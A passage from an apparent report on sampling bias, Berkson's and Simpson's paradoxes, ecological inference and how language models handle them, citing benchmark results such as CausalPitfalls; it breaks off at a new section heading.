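A subtler bias, Berkson's paradox, occurs when both of the things under study affect who gets into the sample. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and in one year 100 of them catch pneumonia and 100 break a leg. The two are unrelated, so 10 of the 100 people with pneumonia also break a leg, the same share as in the rest of the town (90 of 900). Everyone with either condition goes to hospital, and so do 81 of the remaining 810 residents, for other reasons. Among the hospital's 271 patients, 10% of the 100 with pneumonia have a broken leg, compared with 53% of the 171 without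 it (90 people). Someone who looked only at the hospital's records could wrongly conclude that pneumonia protects people from broken legs.

This happens because a patient without pneumonia must be in hospital for some other reason, and a broken leg is a common one. A company's complaints inbox works the same way. Customers write in when a parcel is late or its contents are damaged, and few write in otherwise. In the inbox, late parcels will therefore seem less likely to contain damaged goods than parcels that arrive on time, even if lateness and damage are unrelated among parcels in general. A language model asked to find patterns in the complaints may well report this one as a finding.

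### What bias does to a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that a selected sample produces. Give every member of the population a number R, which is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let G be each person's answer. Write f for the share of the population in the sample, which is also the average of R. The sample's average answer is the population average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G leaves

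error = Cov(R, G)/f

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether they are in the sample. In a random sample ρ is close to zero, typically about 1/√N in size, where N is the number of people in the population.

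Suppose a city of a million people is evenly split on some question and 100,000 of them answer a survey. Then f is 0.1 and the square root is √9, or 3. The standard deviation of an evenly split yes-or-no answer is 0.5. If ρ is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the survey result is 57.5% in favour. This small correlation means that 11.5% of supporters and 8.5% of opponents replied. The usual 95% interval extends only 0.3 points either side of 57.5%.

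A random sample with a standard error of 7.5 points would need just 0.5²/0.075², or about 44, people. So the 100,000 responses are worth about 44 random ones. In general the equivalent random sample has a size of about

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

The company's sample of a thousand volunteers was worse. Its error was 20 points, so it was only as informative as about six customers chosen at random (0.5²/0.2²), and less informative than the ten drawn by lot in the opening example. The 10,000 replies from the larger mailing are also only as informative as about six, because f and ρ are the same.

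Population size matters here, which is unusual in statistics, because the error is ρ√(N − 1) times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. For the city, that is 50 standard errors. For a country with a hundred times as many people, the same response rate and the same ρ, it is 500. The estimate is no further from the truth, but the interval around it is ten times narrower. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". He estimated from a large study of the 2016 US election that ρ was about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, the answers of 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, give an estimate only about as accurate as 400 random answers would.

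*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) checked surveys of Covid-19 vaccination against a known answer, the figures that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled from state and local reports. One survey, which recruited through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week, and another, run by the Census Bureau, had about 75,000. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overstated the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau survey overstated it by 14. Random error in a sample of 250,000 would rarely exceed 0.2 points. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.5, so with a 17-point error, the 250,000 responses were about as accurate as a random sample of no more than nine people.

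*Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that a sample of 99% of the population will be nearly right even if the selection was somewhat biased. This can tempt people to think that getting closer to 99% steadily solves the problem. In the imaginary city, with ρ still at 0.05, a survey of 99% of residents would be off by only a quarter of a point. A survey of half of them would be off by 2.5 points, and hardly any real survey reaches half.

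Ratings of language models have the same weakness. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) took conversations in which users had rated their satisfaction with every reply and deliberately oversampled the replies they had rejected. When a sample contained 5% of the replies, the size of ρ was 0.029, which by Meng's identity moves the average by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The bias was similar to that of a typical online survey panel that anyone can join. It persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

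Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because R is 1 for everyone in it. Finding ρ requires an outside check, such as the CDC's figures or an election result. But we can often calculate how large the bias would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If the company's customers were evenly split, a vote of 700 to 300 would mean that supporters were 2.3 times as likely to reply as opponents, as they were in the example. In another company, with a neutral email and a minor redesign, such a gap would be surprising, and the vote would be fair evidence of a majority. A volunteer vote of 520 to 480 is much weaker evidence, because an even split would produce it if supporters were just 8% more likely to reply. A model that dismisses both votes as unrepresentative claims too little about the 700 to 300 vote.

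### Reading the sample and ignoring its history

People often ignore such differences in where evidence comes from. In a study by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), summarised in Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, participants learned about one person who abused the welfare system. The story made their attitudes to welfare less favourable, whether the researchers described the person as typical or atypical of welfare recipients. If the participants were using the story as evidence about recipients in general, it should have had less effect when the person was described as atypical. However, attitudes are a loose measure of what participants believed about recipients, because a story about fraud can make readers angry at the system without changing their estimate of how common fraud is.

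The psychologist Klaus Fiedler offers a broader account, metacognitive myopia. He argues that people are good at reading the information in front of them, even a lot of it, but are "naïve and almost blind regarding the history and validity of the stimulus data". For example, they can see accurately that most of the restaurants in a list borrowed heavily, but never ask how a restaurant got onto the list. Fiedler does not blame laziness or limited memory, so in his view more effort would not fix it.

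Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, propose that language models have the same fault. Models learn the statistical patterns of a huge body of text, which is a biased sample of the world. On programming forums, for instance, people who know an answer post it, while people who don't know mostly post nothing. The forums therefore contain thousands of answers and very few cases of "nobody here knows", so a model trained on them will tend to produce an answer even when none exists. Scholten and colleagues argue that models reproduce the sample's distortions because they learn it so accurately and have no process that monitors where information came from and corrects for it.

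Users can also bias the sample by how they word a question. Suppose the available text contains 20 good and 20 bad points about a governing party, and 10 of each about the opposition, because governments get more coverage. Half the points about each party are good. But asking for each party's advantages brings up more points about the government, and so does asking for disadvantages. Scholten and colleagues use this hypothetical example to predict that a model's answer would lean towards the government on the first question and against it on the second. They did not test the prediction.

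Scholten and colleagues list five symptoms: models fail to set aside invalid sources, treat repetition as confirmation, neglect how information reached them, prefer whatever has more text written about it, and confuse individuals with groups. They consider the first three well documented and the last two exploratory. Even for the first three, much of the evidence they cite concerns social stereotypes, such as the finding that models are three to six times more likely to link "he" than "she" to high-profile professions like doctor. This is good evidence that skewed text affects a model, but we can infer little from it about what a model does when a user provides a sample and explains where it came from, just as a person with prejudices may still recognise a bad survey. The paper also assumes that models have no monitoring at all, which experiments published in 2026 suggest is too sweeping.

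### Copies of one report

Several of these experiments concern repetition. A hundred newspapers that print the same agency story provide only one report, and counting them as a hundred separate reports is a mistake about how the sample arose. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, used software to compare 200,000 news articles and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies and shared ownership. They then tested whether models count such copies as separate evidence. Each model read one or more reports of a claim about an invented person and judged the claim true or false. The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

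| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

The models could not have known that the claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The 93% for Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore shows its willingness to trust a single report, not its response to copies. The difference between the first two columns shows the effect of copying. The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted far more claims after reading the same text three times. A note that all three reports were reprints of one agency story made no significant difference to either. The number of outlets seemed to affect Llama more than the repetition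 did, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did use the note, but it overreacted. Three reprints of a story provide no more evidence than the story itself, so the acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%, but it fell to zero. Perhaps the wording of the note made the story itself seem suspect. Forcing the model to choose between true and false also exaggerated the effect. When it could answer "unsure", it called 11% of the claims true after a single report and 59% after three copies, and with the note it answered "unsure" every time. Acceptance therefore ended 11 points below the single-report rate, compared with about 64 points below when the model had to choose.

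Real reports are often partly dependent, as when three journalists interview the same witness and each makes their own mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built puzzles of this kind with exact answers. In each puzzle, two sources observe whether a claim is true, and each passes on what it observed through three reports. Each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt gives the model these facts and how strongly errors are correlated among reports from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports when their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 when the correlation is 0.3, 1.3 when it is 0.6, and one when the reports are copies.

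Without instructions on how to count sources, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct probabilities. Telling them to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting, made their answers less accurate whenever the reports were not pure copies. In the 744 puzzles with unrelated errors, both models followed the instruction every time, and their answers went from almost exactly right to typically 21 percentage points off. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, less accurate when the errors were unrelated and more accurate when the reports were copies.

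The best recent models can discount dependent evidence when told exactly how dependent it is. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models strongly discount exact repetitions. These results count against the broad form of Scholten and colleagues' thesis. But in everyday use nobody tells the model the correlation, and the user may not know that two articles come from the same press release.

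A model can also identify the more reliable source without using that information to choose between accounts. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 scenarios in which sources disagreed, and stated how often each source had been right before. They asked separately which source had the better record and which account the model supported. They also swapped the two records while keeping everything else the same. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the more reliable source at least 99.5% of the time. The swap changed how often GPT-6 Sol chose a given account by 100 percentage points, and Qwen's rate by zero. GPT-5.4 identified the better record every time, but the swap changed its rate by only 6 points. Whether reports rested on separate evidence had a larger effect on GPT-5.4, changing its rate by 70 points, compared with less than one point for GPT-6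 Sol.

The scenarios have no single correct answer, so a lower number is not necessarily worse. But if swapping the records never changes a model's choices, the model is giving the records no weight in those choices. In two other Qwen models of the same size, adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect of the swap by 39 and 47 points, compared with a prompt that gave the same evidence without the rule. So asking a model whether a sample is representative would be a poor test by itself, because the model might say "no" and then draw the same conclusion as before.

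### A user's messages as a sample

Many assistants now remember what users have told them and adapt their replies. These messages are a small, selected sample of what a person thinks and does, because people write to an assistant when they need something. Somebody who has asked five questions about divorce law may be unhappily married, a law student or a novelist.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked them to do six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether each claim about the person followed from the three facts, either directly or by one common-sense step. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims did not follow. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 95% of a sample of 400 claims, so its labels seem dependable.

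The tasks explain part of the result. In the most imaginative one, describing the apartment, 59% of claims were unsupported. That task requires the model to invent details about a home it has never seen, yet the scoring counts every invented detail as a fault. Choosing a gift, the most concrete task, is a fairer measure of overreach, and 27% of claims were still unsupported there. The models were also poor judges of their own guesses. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate of unsupported claims, at 49%, but marked only 13% of its claims as unsupported when it checked its own work.

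Tastes also change, so an old message may not reflect what a user wants now. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which, for example, a user says she prefers savoury food and later mentions exploring bakeries. When a preference had become uncertain in this way, only 8.5% of human choices favoured a reply that acted on the old preference. People mostly wanted the assistant to ask, check or offer alternatives.

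Given four possible replies, two of them suitable, eight models picked a suitable one 82% of the time in the uncertain cases. When the models wrote their own replies, only 37% were suitable, and 59% mainly acted on the old preference. GPT-5.4 did best, at 62% suitable. The scoring was strict. It considered only the main thrust of each reply, so one that recommended a savoury dish and then asked whether the user still preferred savoury food could fail. When Dey and colleagues told the models which approach to take, the models followed it 95% of the time. They could therefore write suitable replies but usually did not unless told how, much as the Qwen model recognised the more reliable source but did not use that information.

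### Volunteers, reviews and survivors

Few studies seem to have directly tested the cases that began this section. The closest to online reviews is *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), in which models recommended products after irrelevant or promotional text was added to the options. Claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered the models' accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5%. Sales figures are some evidence of quality, so a careful adviser may give them a little weight. The test doesn't show whether a model would discount a hundred glowing reviews on learning that the seller had asked only satisfied buyers to write them. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of mistakes in causal analysis, includes five datasets on which models have to recognise and correct for Berkson's paradox.

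A direct test would keep the numbers fixed and change only the collection method. In one version of the 700 to 300 vote, the 1,000 votes could come from a random sample of customers, nearly all of whom replied, which supports a claim about all customers. In a second, they could come from volunteers, which supports a claim only about those who replied. A third could leave out how the votes were collected, in which case the best response is usually to ask, or to give an answer that depends on the method. A fourth could add an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the week the email went out, to catch models that become cautious whenever the prompt mentions the method.

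Sample size should vary too. A model that understands random error will be more certain with answers from 10,000 randomly chosen people than with answers from 100. If it also understands bias, it should be barely more certain about the whole population with answers from a million volunteers than with answers from 10,000. Some versions could state the reply rates of supporters and opponents, so that a model could work out that the right estimate is 50%.

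The same method would work for the other biases. For survivorship, one version of the restaurant table would include the closures and the other would omit them under the heading "restaurants open today". For Berkson's paradox, the same counts could come from a hospital's records or from a survey of the whole town. In the number game of Padmanabhan and colleagues, the prompt could say either that a program drew the numbers at random or that a person picked them as examples of even numbers.

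## Group figures and pooled data

A table that covers every member of a population can still mislead, because it usually gives only combined figures. A company may know how many customers in each town are over 65 and how many buy its premium plan, but not how many of the over-65s buy it. A hospital may publish one recovery rate for patients who took a drug and another for those who didn't, without separating the old from the young. These tables include everyone, so they can be free of random error and sampling bias, but a person or a language model that guesses the missing breakdown may claim something false.

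### Robinson's correlations

Ecological inference means inferring facts about individuals from figures about groups, often the inhabitants of an area. The classic warning about it is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which uses 1930 US census data on about 97 million people aged ten and over. Robinson calculated how strongly illiteracy correlated with being Black and with being born abroad, first for individuals, then using percentages for the 48 states, and then using percentages for nine large regions.

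| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Among the foreign-born, 9.9% were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Immigrants had mostly settled where nearly all the native-born could read, while the South had few immigrants and a lot of illiteracy. From the state figures alone, someone could wrongly conclude that immigrants were more likely to be literate than the native-born.

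For race, the state figures give the right direction but greatly exaggerate the strength. About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate. That is a big difference, but most people in both groups could read, so race was a poor guide to whether a particular person could. A correlation of 0.946 makes race look like an almost perfect guide.

Robinson also worked out why correlations between groups tend to be larger. Let r be the correlation across all individuals and r_w the average correlation among individuals who live in the same area. Let η_X and η_Y, which run from 0 to 1, measure how strongly each characteristic clusters by area. The correlation between the area figures is then

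r_e = [r − r_w × √(1 − η_X²) × √(1 − η_Y²)] / (η_X × η_Y)

Suppose r is 0.20, r_w is 0.15, and the two clustering measures are 0.4 and 0.2. The numerator is about 0.065 and the denominator is 0.08, so the area correlation is 0.82, about four times the individual one. Averaging over an area cancels most of the differences between individuals and leaves mainly the differences between places. Averaging over larger areas cancels more of them, which is why regions gave higher correlations than states.

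Group data can support some conclusions about individuals, as data from a single polling district can show. Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot substitute for individual ones, but some researchers still go too far and refuse to draw any conclusion about individuals from group data.

### What one precinct can establish

Suppose a precinct has 100 voters. Sixty belong to group A, and 70 of the 100 chose candidate X. The ballot is secret, so nobody knows how many of the 60 chose X. But only 40 voters are outside group A, so even if all of them chose X, the other 30 votes must have come from group A. All 60 members of the group could also have chosen X, so the group's support for X was between 50% and 100%.

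In symbols, let a be the share of group A that chose X and b the share of everyone else. The total fixes a weighted average of the two:

0.6a + 0.4b = 0.7, so a = (0.7 − 0.4b)/0.6

Setting b to 1 gives a = 0.5. Setting b to 0 gives 1.17, which is impossible, so the upper limit is 1. The same reasoning puts b between 25% and 100%. In general, if a group makes up a share x of the voters and a share y of all voters chose X, support within the group lies between

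the larger of 0 and (y − (1 − x))/x, and the smaller of 1 and y/x

These are the Duncan–Davis bounds, which two sociologists published in 1953. Unlike a confidence interval, they hold with certainty as long as the counts are right. A precinct with a million voters and the same percentages would have the same bounds. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) extends them to quantities other than yes-or-no choices and proposes the width of the range as a measure of how wrong an ecological inference could be.

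The bounds establish that at least half of group A voted for X, but not that group A supported X more than other voters did. The precinct's totals are also consistent with 50% support in group A and 100% outside it, so the second claim could be false, even though it sounds natural when A is the majority and X won.

How much can be inferred about a group's vote from a precinct's totals depends on the precinct's make-up. If 95% of the voters belonged to group A and 70% of all voters chose X, support within A would have to lie between 68% and 74%. A language model would be underclaiming if it refused to estimate that support on the ground that nothing about individuals can be inferred from group data. *On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) describes a precinct at the other extreme, with 100 Hispanic and 400 other voters, where a Hispanic candidate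 gets 90 votes. The Hispanic voters could have cast any number of those votes, from none to all 90.

### Goodman's line and King's method

When the bounds are too wide to be useful, researchers combine many precincts. The simplest method, which the statistician Leo Goodman proposed in 1953, is to plot each precinct as a point, with group A's share of the voters along the bottom and candidate X's share of the vote up the side, and fit a straight line through the points. The height of the line at 100% estimates support for X within group A, and its height at 0% estimates support among everyone else.

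A second precinct of the same size has 20% of its voters in group A and gives X 50% of its votes. In the first precinct, A's share is 40 points higher and X's vote is 20 points higher. Extending a straight line through the two precincts gives 90% support for X in group A and 40% among the rest, a gap of 50 points.

The calculation assumes that each group's support for X is unrelated to how large the group is locally. Suppose instead that everyone in a precinct supports X at the same rate whatever their group, 70% in the first precinct and 50% in the second. Overall support is then 65% in group A and 57% among the rest, a gap of only 8 points. Both assumptions reproduce the published totals exactly, so checking against those totals cannot show which is right.

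Real elections can be far from Goodman's assumption. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives the example of George Wallace, who ran for US president in 1968 as a segregationist. In North Carolina, he did best in the counties with the most Black residents, so the line suggests that Black voters favoured him. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters reported voting for him. White people in counties with many Black residents were more likely to support Wallace than white people elsewhere. In neighbouring South Carolina, the line sloped the other way.

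Goodman's line can also give impossible answers. If X had won 30% in the second precinct rather than 50%, the estimate for group A would be 110%. The political scientist Gary King set out to fix this and other problems in his 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, which Cosma Shalizi's 1999 review explains in plain terms. King starts from the Duncan–Davis bounds. Each precinct's totals restrict the pair (a, b) to a line segment inside a square whose sides run from 0% to 100%. King then assumes that the true pairs all come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at the edges of the square. He chooses the distribution that makes the observed segments most probable, then estimates each precinct's pair from the part of the distribution that lies along its segment. This guarantees possible answers and, unlike Goodman's line, gives an estimate for every precinct.

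King's model still makes the main assumption. It draws every precinct's pair from the same distribution, whatever the precinct's make-up, and Kuriwaki and McCartan show that this amounts to Goodman's condition. The model uses the data more efficiently if the condition holds but is biased if it doesn't.

Freedman and colleagues made this objection at the time. They ran King's software on data with known answers and found its estimates far from the truth, about as inaccurate as Goodman's. The crude assumption that neighbours vote alike did better. In *Rejoinder to King* (1999), they grant that King's method works on some datasets but argue that his checks for failure do not distinguish those from the ones where it fails. Shalizi was more favourable. In the datasets that King reports, about 80% of the true values fell inside his 80% intervals, as they should. Both findings can be true if King's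 assumption roughly held in his examples and not in Freedman's, but a user with only the totals doesn't know which kind of dataset they have.

A larger recent test suggests more caution about the size of estimates than about their direction. North Carolina publishes each voter's race and party registration, so Kuriwaki and McCartan could add up 5.1 million records into totals for 2,465 precincts, apply the methods to those totals, and compare the estimates with the actual figures. Among white voters, 19.5% were registered Democrats, compared with 73.8% of Black voters, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. All four methods exaggerated the gap, partly because heavily Black precincts have the most influence on the line, and Black voters there are more Democratic than those elsewhere. A newer method that accounts for local income, age, education and distance from a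 city reduced the error by about 6 points.

The error was in the opposite direction for voters who back different parties in different contests. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters also voted for the Republican candidate for Congress, but the estimate from the line was 9%. For Donald Trump's voters, the same line gave an estimate of 102%.

Kuriwaki and McCartan also asked how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn each result. In the registration data, they could think of nothing strong enough to reduce the racial gap to zero. For the Wallace vote, leaving out which state a county was in could reverse the answer. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, a later paper by King and co-authors, relaxes the assumption and reports a range instead of a single estimate, with 8,430 datasets of known truth to test the method on. A model that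 reads a table of area figures should also state the bounds first, then say that any narrower estimate depends on an assumption the table can't confirm.

### What is known about models and group figures

There seems to be no published test of whether language models respect these limits. The prediction by Scholten and colleagues that models confuse individuals with groups is untested, but it is plausible given work they cite by A. Wang and colleagues (2025) on how models disregard variation within demographic groups. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the ecological fallacy among the fallacies for models to recognise, but a model that recognises it in a short argument could still commit it when analysing a user's spreadsheet. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) use the term in an unrelated sense in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy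 in Larger LMs with Human Context*, to mean treating several texts by one person as if different people had written them.

More research exists on whether models can predict people's answers from their demographics. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), four models reconstructed Czech voting from voter profiles. Education and age affected the predictions most in all four, in line with earlier research on how education divides voters. The paper suggests that the training data already contained thousands of articles linking demographic groups to parties, which the models needed only to compress. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets on human behaviour to test how well models reproduce the answers of whole groups, and found that they perform worst on specific demographic groups.

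These studies test what models know about groups, but a model can know a group figure perfectly and still draw conclusions the figure doesn't support. Suppose a survey of individuals finds that 70% of retired teachers support a policy. The survey recorded occupation and opinion for the same people, so using this figure is not ecological inference. The figure supports a 70% chance that a randomly chosen retired teacher is in favour. A model overreaches if it tells a user that a particular retired teacher supports the policy. It also goes wrong if it simulates a hundred retired teachers by giving each the most likely answer, because it will then report unanimous support.

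The Duncan–Davis bounds would make a direct test easy to write, because they determine exactly which conclusions the totals support. A tester could give a model the totals for the precinct above and ask whether group A supported X more than other voters did. The correct answer is that the totals aren't enough to tell. In other versions, group A could make up 95% of the precinct, which would justify a fairly precise statement about A, or the tester could provide figures for individuals, which would also justify comparing A with other voters.

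### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, the breakdown by group contradicts the totals. Unlike in the precinct example, somebody may have that breakdown. Suppose 200 patients have the same illness, and half of them take a drug.

| | Drug: recovered | No drug: recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Old | 3 of 10 (30%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| All patients | 75 of 100 (75%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

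Patients on the drug recover far more often overall than patients without it, but less often within each age group, young and old.

The drug group has the higher overall recovery rate because more of its patients were young. Young patients recover more often with or without the drug, and they made up 90 of the 100 people who took it but only 10 of the 100 who didn't. Each overall rate is an average of the young and old rates, weighted by the share of patients in each age group. With the drug, it is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%, or 75%. Without the drug, it is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40%, or 45%.

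The analyst adjusts for age by applying the same age mix to both treatments. Half of the 200 patients are young, so the adjusted recovery rate is (80% + 30%)/2 = 55% with the drug and (90% + 40%)/2 = 65% without it. The adjustment changes the drug's apparent benefit of 30 percentage points to an apparent harm of 10 points.

Concluding that the drug is harmful would also go beyond the evidence. Two of the four groups contain only ten patients, and the standard error of the adjusted difference is about 9 points, so the 95% interval runs from a harm of 28 points to a benefit of 8. The table supports the claim that the drug's apparent success came from the age of the patients who took it, but leaves open whether the drug does some harm or has no effect. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the interval would run from 4 to 16 points of harm, and the claim of harm would be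 justified. The misleading overall difference is more than four standard errors from zero even with 200 patients, so a significance test on the pooled figures would have made the error more convincing.

The most extreme effect of pooling is a complete reversal of the relation found in the subgroups. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) distinguishes this from milder effects, such as a relation that appears only in the pooled data and one that is stronger there than in any subgroup.

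### When splitting the data is wrong

The breakdown is nearer the truth in this example, but the pooled figures can be nearer in another example with the same numbers. The same table could come from a trial in which doctors gave the drug to half of the patients at random and measured everyone's blood pressure a week later. The "young" group would become the patients with normal blood pressure after a week, and the "old" group those with high blood pressure. Of the 100 patients on the drug, 90 would then have normal pressure, compared with 10 of the other 100, because the drug works by lowering blood pressure.

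This time the overall figures are right, and the drug raises recovery from 45% to 75%. Splitting by blood pressure compares treated patients with the few untreated ones whose pressure was normal anyway, which leaves out the drug's benefit. The lower rates within each row might reflect a side effect, or the patients whose pressure came down without help might have been healthier to begin with.

The counts are identical in both versions, so no calculation on them can show which comparison to trust. That depends on what caused what. Age is a confounder because it influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, and the drug cannot change it. The analyst should therefore compare patients of the same age. Blood pressure a week later is a result of the treatment, so an analyst who wants the drug's total effect should not split patients by it. Splitting can also create a relation where none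 exists, as in the Berkson's paradox example of hospital patients. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) describes imbalance in a confounder as the most widely discussed source of Simpson's paradox and cites a review that identifies three causal structures behind it.

Sometimes both comparisons are correct and answer different questions. *SleuthBench* (2026) models its test questions on a well-known medical case, in which pneumonia patients who also had asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had sent them to intensive care sooner and treated them more aggressively. The overall figure is the right one for predicting how many of these patients will die under present care. But using it to decide whether they can safely go home could be fatal, because the doctor needs to know how they would fare with ordinary treatment.

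*Explaining the "Why"* (2026) recounts that the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 30.35% of women who applied for graduate study in 1973, compared with 44.52% of men, and that the gap arose mainly because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. An analyst has to compare rates within departments to find out whether they favoured men over women who applied to the same programme, but the overall rates correctly show whether women ended up with fewer places per application. A model that replies "this is Simpson's paradox, so there was no discrimination" has addressed one possible kind of discrimination and ignored others, such as a university's decision to offer fewer places in the subjects that women chose.

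### The CausalPitfalls benchmark

The most extensive test of models on such problems is CausalPitfalls, the benchmark in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*. Its 15 challenges, in six categories, include Simpson's paradox, selection bias, telling cause from effect, and judging whether a result from one population carries over to another. For each challenge, the researchers generated five datasets of more than 500 records from known causal rules, so the right answers are certain. Each challenge also has five questions, 75 in all, which ask for the same analysis with progressively fewer hints. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest question names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it, and asks whether the paradox is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

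Ten models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, took the test in two ways. With direct prompting, the model received the raw data and had to answer without running code. With code, it saw the column names and ten sample rows, wrote a program to analyse the full dataset, and interpreted the output. GPT-4o graded the answers against a list of criteria for each challenge. For Simpson's paradox, a model earned full marks if it identified the confounder, described the relation within each subgroup correctly and stated that the overall figure was misleading. It earned nothing if it relied on the overall figure alone.

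The table gives the scores of seven of the ten as percentages of the available marks. "No hints" refers to the hardest question in all 15 challenges.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, code | Simpson's, direct | Simpson's, code | No hints, direct | No hints, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41 | 43 | 47 | 76 | 18 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 37 | 26 | 62 | 8 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32 | 36 | 37 | 59 | 16 | 17 |
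| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24 | 32 | 34 | 56 | 8 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 29 | 30 | 47 | 8 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 20 | 28 | 34 | 5 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 8 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest average score, 43% with code. Code helped more on Simpson's paradox than on most other challenges because, without it, a model has to count recoveries by age and treatment across more than 500 rows of text, and a miscount will spoil an otherwise sound analysis. The scores with code are therefore a better guide to what these models understood. The weakest models, however, did worse with code because their programs often failed to run. With one chance to correct the program, Mistral 7B improved from 8% to 18% and o4-mini from 43% to 45%.

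The hints made a large difference. o4-mini's score fell from 61% on the easiest questions to 18% on the hardest with direct prompting, and from 57% to 33% with code. People who bring a table to a language model seldom name the confounder, so the hardest questions are closest to everyday use. The drop suggests that the models could often adjust for a confounder when asked but did not see the need themselves, much as GPT-5-mini sometimes failed to explain what sample sizes implied even when it was given them.

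Part of the drop may come from the grading, though. The easy question on Simpson's paradox also asks for 95% confidence intervals and a recommendation, and the criteria for several challenges award marks for items like these or for a suitable statistical method. A model that got a bare question and answered it correctly in two sentences would lose marks for omitting things it wasn't asked for. The researchers also limited replies to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which may have cut some of them short. So a score of 33% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the conclusions were wrong.

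GPT-4o's grading was also imperfect. Three doctoral students in statistics marked 150 of the answers, and GPT-4o's marks differed from theirs by an average of 11% of the available marks. The researchers regard this as close agreement, but it is a large difference for a test on which most models averaged below 40%. In the category that includes Simpson's paradox, the difference was 8%. Errors of this size could easily reorder models with similar scores. They could not explain o4-mini's rise from 47% to 76% unless GPT-4o marked answers that came with computer output much more leniently.

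o4-mini's 76% may also overstate how often it understood the problem, because the third variable in every Simpson's dataset is a confounder, so splitting by it is always right. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) has a similar item about two university departments, where the expected answer is also to compare within groups. A model that had only learned to split by any available column would do well on both. The selection-bias challenge in CausalPitfalls offers a partial check, because its datasets involve Berkson's paradox, so splitting by the third variable is a mistake. With code, o4-mini scored 48% there, GPT-4.1 32% and DeepSeek-chat 18%, all far below their scores on Simpson's paradox. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because full marks for selection bias require more, including a suitable method of correction. But the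 gap is what we would expect if the models were better at splitting data than at recognizing when to split it.

### A drink with two names

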